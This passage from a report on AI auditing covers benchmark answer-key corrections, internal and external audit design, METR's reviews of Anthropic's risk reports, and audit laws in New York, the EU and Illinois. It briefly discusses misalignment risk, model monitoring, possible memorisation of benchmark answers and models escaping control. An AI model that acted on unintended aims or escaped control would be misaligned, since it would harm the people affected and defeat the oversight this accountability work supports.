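A report is most useful when the maker can repair the benchmark from it and a buyer can see how the repair affects the scores. This could be the pharmacist's summary for DoseCheck, once the university group has accepted the corrections:

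| Entry | DoseCheck 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Standard | Each key must match the arithmetic in the national formulary |
| Review | The pharmacist recalculated all 200 answers before looking at the keys |
| Changes | Six corrected keys, with the item numbers, old and new answers, and calculations |
| Scores on version 1.0 | Model A 87%, Model B 85% |
| Scores on version 1.1 | Model A 85%, Model B 87% |
| Scores on the 194 unchanged items | Both models 87.1% |
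| Possible contamination | Model A matched five of the six wrong keys; its developer hasn't disclosed the training data |
| Remaining fault | The grader still rejects 11.3 ml on item 117 |
| Funding and access | The hospital paid; the university group supplied the models' responses |
| Replies | The university group accepted all six corrections; the developer of Model A has not replied |

The unchanged items form a "clean subset". The auditor has to use the same subset for every model and choose it without regard to which models pass, to avoid the kind of bias that probably inflated the corrected HLE-Physics score.

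A clean subset is also smaller, which makes its scores less precise. On SWE-Bench Pro, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ±2.9 percentage points with all 731 tasks, and ±3.6 with the 482 that OpenAI's engineers kept. Removing 249 broken tasks is worth that small loss of precision. If only 50 tasks remained, the margin would be much larger, at about ±11 points.

Auditors should publish the full list of faulty items with the summary so that others can check their decisions. If the items are private test questions, personal data or illegal images, auditors can publish the totals and send the list privately.

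### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Most people who see a score will never look for a separate audit report. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, therefore argues that every leaderboard should include an audit trail with its scores. The trail would describe how reviewers checked the benchmark and what they removed, any hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leakage, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part.

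Ganhotra's main example is OpenAI, which published its findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without labels for the individual tasks. A buyer with an old SWE-Bench Pro score therefore can't use OpenAI's audit to recalculate it. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still report their coding scores, now with footnotes about memorisation.

Disclosing hidden requirements makes a test easier, but a model shouldn't have to guess a function name that the test requires and the instruction omits. Cost is a stronger objection, since small research teams can't pay five engineers to review each task. They could still publish an honest record of what they have and haven't checked. Even one line saying that nobody has checked the answer keys would be useful to anyone comparing models.

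The proposal also depends on leaderboard operators to adopt it and describe their own work accurately, a weakness it shares with datasheets. Buyers could help by ignoring scores without an audit trail. Labels for individual tasks would make false statements riskier, because outsiders could check a few of the labels.

Outsiders can't do this with a developer's private benchmarks, though Ganhotra would apply the same standard to those. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for the previous model. It didn't disclose what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them. An audit trail written by OpenAI would help, but readers would have to trust it unless the company also let an outside auditor inspect the tasks.

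## Designing internal and external audit systems

Outside auditors of a private benchmark can check only what the developer's staff have recorded and agree to show them. A good audit system therefore begins inside the company, with a procedure that produces records and gives someone a chance to stop a release. Outside auditors need enough independence and access to test those records, and some protection if the company dislikes the result.

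### The internal audit procedure

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a five-stage audit for a company's own staff to do before launching a product. The paper illustrates the audit with two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes the picture when someone smiles and a tool that predicts child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it must meet. The product team supplies the product requirements, and the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which records who could be harmed and how badly. Independent experts and people from marginalised groups should contribute to the ethical review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

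**Mapping.** The auditors find out who built each part of the system and interview them. They produce a stakeholder map and interview notes. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. For the child abuse tool, a false alarm could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

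**Artefact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to confirm that the required documents exist. These include datasheets and model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can make the product team write it. They also need to read the documents and check them for errors. The paper's own example describes CelebA, the dataset behind the smile detector, as 85.8% darker-skinned, but that figure is probably the lighter-skinned share, since most of the celebrities in the dataset are light-skinned.

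During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the worst failures on their list. They then draw up a risk chart that combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity.

**Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree on an action plan with the engineers. They gather all the documents into a design history file and write a summary report. The company could approve the smile detector after retraining it on more varied photographs, but it might postpone or cancel the child abuse screening tool.

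The procedure gives the auditors no veto. They present their findings to the company's leaders, who decide whether to launch.

### A release that depends on a benchmark score

Model A's developer could use the same procedure before selling the model to hospitals. In this version of the example, the product team has decided in advance to release Model A if it scores at least 86% on DoseCheck.

| Stage | Main documents | Entries for Model A |
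|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment | Nurses will use the model for children's doses; it must score 86% |
| Mapping | Stakeholder map, interview notes, list of failures | Who chose DoseCheck, who ran it, and what a tenfold overdose would do |
| Artefact collection | Checklist, datasheet, model card | Nobody recorded how many variants the team tested |
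| Testing | Test results, risk chart | Six wrong keys; a corrected score of 85%; three tenfold overdoses |
| Reflection | Action plan, design history file, summary report | Postpone the release until the team has fixed the overdoses and retested |

The company could have stopped the release during scoping if nobody could explain why an exam score was relevant to a hospital ward. The checklist gives it another chance to stop the release, because Raji and colleagues want the required documents in place before the review begins. A missing record should therefore delay the launch, provided the company can't launch without an audit.

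The corrected score of 85% is below the threshold that the team set in advance. But a score on 200 questions has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so it would be unwise to decide based only on the difference between 85% and 87%.

The overdoses are a much better reason to stop. Three in 200 is 1.5%, so a hospital that asked Model A about 400 similar doses a week would get about six tenfold overdoses. That would be unacceptable even if the model's overall score were 95%. The developer should set a separate limit for dangerous errors, name the person who can stop the release, and require a written reason from anyone who overrules the auditors.

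### Why internal audit is not enough

Internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, as the 2020 paper acknowledges, and their work can turn into reputation management. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues add that internal audits tend to address the concerns of regulators and customers. For example, a company that makes software for the police will listen more to officers than to the people they police.

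Internal auditors may also choose problems that are easy to measure. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of concentrating on fairness while neglecting harder questions about privacy, misinformation or whether the product works. A company can also ignore or suppress what its staff find, as Facebook reportedly did with researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Model A's internal auditors could report all six wrong keys to their managers, and the company could still use "87%" in its next advertisement.

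Internal audit remains necessary because employees have more access than outsiders and can intervene before anyone is harmed. The internal audit's records also give an outside auditor something specific to verify.

### Choosing and supervising outside auditors

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit programmes in other fields, including organic food, company accounts and nursing homes, and reviewed research on what makes audits work. They warn that an outside audit may differ little from an internal one if the company selects and pays the auditor, controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has few obligations afterwards.

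There is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their work. In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they inspected. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their work, so payment may not explain the whole improvement. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Raji and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator or accreditation body should choose AI auditors, or that a central fund should pay them.

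Other business with the company can compromise an auditor too. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Familiarity can also make auditors less strict. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. Rotating auditors regularly might help, but the evidence is mixed because a new auditor has to learn how the company works.

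All the third-party programmes gave auditors access to non-public information, but the company being audited shouldn't control what they see. Labour and safety audits by the accountancy firm PwC missed major violations when managers screened the documents and interviews. Advance notice can also distort results. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported that wards were cleaner around the time of inspections. An AI auditor could avoid this by choosing test questions that the developer hasn't seen.

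Training and standards make auditors more consistent. In one study, food inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review helped. Clear rules reduced errors in Belgian financial audits, but very detailed rules can encourage box-ticking. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licensing, because licensing reduces the supply of auditors and hasn't reliably improved quality.

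They also propose repeating audits and keeping a register of audit reports, or at least of summaries. Repeat audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after promising to stop. The register could give companies time to fix problems. For example, the PCAOB, the US board that oversees financial auditors, keeps some of its criticisms private if the audit firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

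This is good evidence about incentives, but most of it comes from audits of factories, cars and company accounts. Those auditors usually had an established standard to apply, which AI auditors often lack. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that the features may work only in combination. For example, an auditor with full access may achieve little without independence.

People who audit AI systems broadly support these ideas. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in the field and interviewed ten of its leaders. The paper recommends mandatory independent audits against defined standards, disclosure of key findings for peer review, a role for the people most likely to be harmed, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly including accreditation.

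Better software won't supply these things. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale et al., 2024) reports interviews with 35 audit practitioners and catalogues several hundred audit tools. Many of the tools help with setting standards or evaluating a system, but practitioners also need help with discovering harms and campaigning for change. The pharmacist likewise has several programs that can find a wrong answer key, but none that can make the university group correct it.

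### Levels of access and assurance

Each level of access supports different conclusions about Model A's score:

| The auditor has | The auditor can establish | The auditor still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, keys and the published score | Whether the keys are correct | Whether Model A really scored 87% |
| The ability to run the model | Whether the current version can repeat the score | How many variants the developer tried |
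| Internal reports and test logs | What the developer recorded about variants and prompts | Whether the records are complete |
| Training data and staff interviews | Whether copies of the questions were in that data, and why staff chose this version | Whether anyone withheld data or evidence |
| Continuing access like an employee's | Whether staff follow the stated procedure on the next model | That no concealment occurred |

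Brundage and colleagues propose a general system for auditing leading AI companies, with four levels that depend partly on how much access auditors have. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The first level, AAL-1, reflects best practice as of the proposal in January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of leading models. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced companies to reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

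The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company because testing one component can give a false picture of the overall risk. A DoseCheck score, for instance, doesn't show whether staff can change the model after the test without telling anyone.

Auditors could visit the company's premises to study its most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review.

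Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. To create demand for audits, they want governments to require them when buying AI systems and to clarify how insurance covers AI risks. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. The levels are still useful because, unlike "independently audited", "AAL-1" gives a buyer some idea of how much the auditor took on trust.

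Some evidence suggests that deeper access leads to firmer conclusions. The nonprofit METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the access allowed its staff to put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the progress report for its supporters, so this is a favourable account of its own work.

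### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 argued that its models as of July were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by acting on aims their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were reliable.

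They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than it would to an outsider with only the public report.

A reviewer can therefore accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. Such a review is more informative than a pass or fail because readers can see when the conclusion might stop being true. If the main reason for reassurance is that a model has limited capability, a more capable model needs a new assessment. The pharmacist could similarly report that Model A probably handles simple doses well, but that its 87% score on a faulty benchmark is weak evidence of this.

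Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

METR then got much deeper access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

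Readers can't properly check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could at least state that the redactions mattered, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

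In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was compatible with that number, but few readers would have guessed it was so close to 2.

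### Protection for auditors without a contract

METR had Anthropic's permission. Many other auditors have to work without it, and Raji and colleagues describe the legal pressure some have faced. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertisements, Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 paper on European audits, argues that researchers and civil society are vital to oversight, so threats like these could remove some of the most useful auditors.

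*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers offer two protections to people who do safety research in good faith. These are a legal safe harbour, which means the company won't sue them for the research, and a technical safe harbour, which means it won't suspend their accounts for it. The technical safe harbour matters because safety testing can look like misuse. For example, a researcher who repeatedly asks a model for dangerous doses may trigger the same automatic ban as someone planning a poisoning.

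A malicious user could pretend to be a researcher to claim the protection of a safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would avoid creating a gap in liability for harm. This condition is sensible as long as the company isn't the only judge of good faith. A safe harbour doesn't give auditors access to hidden training data, so it can't replace a contracted audit.

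Researchers also need somewhere to send their findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. This goes beyond the common practice in software security of privately notifying a single maker. If the pharmacist found that a certain wording led Model A to give tenfold overdoses, other companies' models might have the same flaw. One report could reach all those companies and the hospitals that use the models.

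### Payment, confidentiality, cost and false credibility

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture illustrates the problem of companies paying their own auditors. Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

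Research on other industries gives good reason for concern that Accenture will be lenient, though none of this proves it. Until a common fund exists, the companies should at least publish the fee, their other business with each other and the terms for ending the contract. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Commercial pressure may affect the whole profession, not just individual contracts. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional audit firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital.

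An auditor's independence also depends on more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic gave six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's in October and cannot veto their conclusions. This answers part of the criticism. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence also counts in its favour, but METR still can't compel the company to continue providing access or act on a finding.

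Confidentiality is sometimes justified, since a full report could expose security weaknesses or help a competitor. But secrecy is especially harmful while auditors are still working out their methods. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't use it to find mistakes in an auditor's judgement or develop better standards. Benchmark audits usually need less secrecy, because only the private questions have to stay hidden.

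The cost of an audit should depend on what could go wrong. Raji and colleagues cite an average of $2.2 million for a public company to comply with US financial reporting rules, which would ruin many small AI developers. Checking 200 answer keys takes a few days, and a hospital could reasonably demand that check from any supplier. An audit with months of access to training data and staff makes more sense for a company whose models could cause a catastrophe.

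Narrow audits also make audit-washing easier. HireVue's auditor reviewed the documents for only one of its job assessments and didn't independently test the data or models. Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method, but this didn't address complaints about how it had collected people's photographs. The developer of Model A could likewise advertise an "independent audit" if the pharmacist checked only the answer keys. The pharmacist can make this harder by putting the scope and the finding in one sentence: "I checked 200 answer keys and found six errors, but I did not test whether Model A is safe to use."

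## Laws that require audits or evaluation evidence

METR depends on Anthropic's permission, and the pharmacist can't make Model A's developer answer a letter, but a law can require a developer to submit to an audit or hand over its test results. Its effect depends on whom it covers, what standard it sets, who sees the result and what consequences follow a bad one. Few existing laws deal directly with wrong answer keys or faulty datasets, so an auditor has to work out which of these faults each law could apply to.

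### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

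The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculation in a rule that took effect on 5 July 2023. For a tool that selects candidates, it is:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool scores candidates instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. These figures come from the rule's own example, with the rates recalculated to one decimal place:

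| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |

The ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, though other discrimination laws still apply.

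The last row of the table contains an error. The rule's breakdown of the same applicants by both sex and race includes only 395 Hispanic applicants, of whom 172 were selected. Thirteen people of unknown sex could account for the missing applicants, but not for the 32 missing selections. With the smaller figures, the ratio is 0.84 instead of 0.97. The table is only an illustration, but adding up the subgroup counts and comparing them with the totals is a quick check on a real audit.

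A single selection can also change a small group's ratio substantially. In the example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate.

### How employers' discretion weakened the law

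For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students spent up to 30 minutes per employer in autumn 2023 searching for the required documents as a job seeker might. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the employers without a published audit report had broken the law. The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own use meets these conditions, so two companies can use the same tool and only one of them may need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.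 The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be withholding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a low published ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and then not posted them. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

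*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger collection of 116 audits and found less favourable results, with 53% having at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to count towards the 53%.

Many of the audits were also poor. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Some auditors used invented test data, including applicant scores from a random number generator. 83% of the audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants.

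To see how much this missing information could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

The city's example has 250 unknown applicants. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170 ÷ 640 (26.6%) to 420 ÷ 640 (65.6%), which gives a ratio between 0.51 and 1.27. Under this kind of assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues recognise is unrealistic, 70% of the ratios they tested could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still high enough to make a published ratio of 0.85 unconvincing.

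Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

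Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This is a serious gap, because rejected applicants rarely know whether a tool was involved.

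Audits under the law would rarely reveal a defective dataset or benchmark. An impact ratio can show an effect of biased training data, but the auditor doesn't have to look for the cause. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good employees, which impact ratios don't measure. A hospital that hired nurses by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample.

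### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU AI Act regulates data and models more directly, but its duties start at different times. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes amendments, now in force, that delayed several of them. The main dates for an auditor are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation and training-data summaries for new general-purpose models; risk evaluations for the most advanced ones |
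| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including many hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

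The December 2026 ban covers systems designed to produce such images and systems that foreseeably do so because they lack reasonable safeguards. It concerns what a system can produce, so finding abuse images in a training set would not by itself prove a breach. Possessing those images is generally a crime under other laws, however.

### Data governance for high-risk systems

Of the rules discussed here, Article 10 of the AI Act is the most likely to expose a faulty dataset. It requires the training, validation and testing data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases and gaps, and document where it came from and how they prepared it.

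A model that calculates children's doses would probably count as a medical device, so these duties would likely apply to Model A from August 2028. If its developer used DoseCheck as testing data, the six wrong keys would be relevant evidence, but they wouldn't automatically prove a breach, because "as far as possible" leaves room to argue about what a reasonable check would have found. The developer would still be in a weak position, since one pharmacist found all six in a few days.

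For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the developer assesses its own compliance, and national authorities can inspect it later. Products such as medical devices often need an outside assessment as well. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, Orrick explains that a stand-alone system already on the market by December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless the developer substantially modifies it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

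The amendments could also help with the missing information that spoiled many audits in New York, because they let more developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. Developers must first consider using other data, and the processing must be strictly necessary. The amendments remove one excuse for not testing for bias, but they don't require anyone to test.

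### Training-data summaries in Europe and California

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the domains that supplied the most web data. The summary could show that a developer had used a LAION dataset, but it probably wouldn't mention a dataset as small as WardTalk, or a forum post containing item 117.

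California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 to developers that offer generative AI systems to people in the state. They must post a high-level summary of their training data on their website, including where the datasets came from, roughly how many data points they contain, when the data was collected and how the developer cleaned it. They must also disclose whether the datasets include personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.

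The disclosure that AB 2013 requires resembles a short datasheet, and nobody has to check the answers. The law contains no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices. The European summary has stronger legal backing because the European Commission can fine a developer that fails to publish one.

Neither summary is detailed enough for an auditor to search for benchmark questions or abusive images. But the summaries can help when someone else has already found the fault. For example, if a developer names a dataset that its makers have withdrawn, a journalist or customer can ask which version the developer used and whether it removed the harmful entries.

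### The Commission's power to test models

The AI Act also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", the most capable general-purpose models, to notify the Commission, evaluate the models with standardised, up-to-date methods, try to make them fail, and reduce the risks they find. Most of the evidence goes to the Commission's AI Office, and the public sees much less.

Until August 2026 the AI Office could discuss this evidence with developers but couldn't penalise them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. According to The Next Web, the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information.

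*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission's evaluators ask for a model's weights (the internal numbers set by training), its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off any logs that would record their tests, which helps keep private test questions out of the next model's training data.

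The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer or any other developer in at least the past 12 months. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

With this access, an evaluator could check the answer keys of a private benchmark, read the model's failed responses and search the training data for the questions. No other law in this section gives anyone a better chance of catching a defective benchmark. But the European Commission is not required to check benchmarks, and in its account of the new powers, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice".

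The Commission may also lack the staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. OpenAI needed five engineers per task to review part of one coding benchmark, so the Commission will have to choose its targets carefully.

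### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, does require independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company must pay for a yearly audit of how it meets its duties, which include assessing the risks from its algorithms. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it won't.

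The Commission and a national regulator receive the report, and the company later publishes it with confidential parts removed. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. This routine is better than the AI Act's because audits happen even when no regulator suspects a problem. However, the company chooses and pays its auditor, which could compromise the auditor's independence.

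An auditor could, for example, use this law to question the data behind a platform's hate-speech filter if the filter's errors affected the risks to users. The law wouldn't cover a benchmark such as DoseCheck or a model sold directly to hospitals, but it can cover a generative AI tool on a large platform. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared there, focusing on X's AI tool, Grok.

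### Published frameworks in California and New York, and audits in Illinois

Three US states regulate developers of the most powerful models. The main duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

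| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

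The public can read the frameworks, and state authorities receive the incident reports. But the law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its framework. An outsider who reads only the published framework would have trouble detecting a false claim, though it might still come out because employees can report violations and both laws protect whistleblowers.

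Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have shown competence in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must cover any material departures from the framework the developer is required to publish, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Morrison Foerster says the duty to publish the framework also begins in January 2028, although the law as a whole takes effect a year earlier.

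The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, while keeping the full report itself. The redacted copy could give the state too favourable a picture, a problem METR found with the public version of Anthropic's risk report. The attorney general could presumably demand the full Illinois report in an investigation, but would first need a reason to ask for it.

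Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work. That is true of the procedures, but not necessarily of the tests they rely on. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to delay any model that scores above 60% on a benchmark of dangerous skills. A model scores 45% because the grader rejects many correct answers, and the developer releases it. The developer has followed its framework, so an auditor could report full compliance.

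An auditor would be more likely to find the fault if the framework committed the company to checking the benchmark, or if the auditor treated sound measurement as part of the company's internal controls. The requirement to report on those controls gives a conscientious auditor a reason to treat measurement that way, but a less thorough one could confirm only that the test took place.

None of this covers wrong dose calculations. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain kinds of unsupervised conduct by a model, or a model escaping control. Model A's tenfold overdoses could harm many children over a year without meeting that definition.

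### Flexible rules or fixed standards

Illinois lets each developer write much of the standard for its own audit. Supporters of fixed standards can point to New York City, where compliance was impossible to measure because employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them. Wright and colleagues would apply the city's law to any tool that reduces job seekers' data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that publishing an audit isn't riskier than hiding it.

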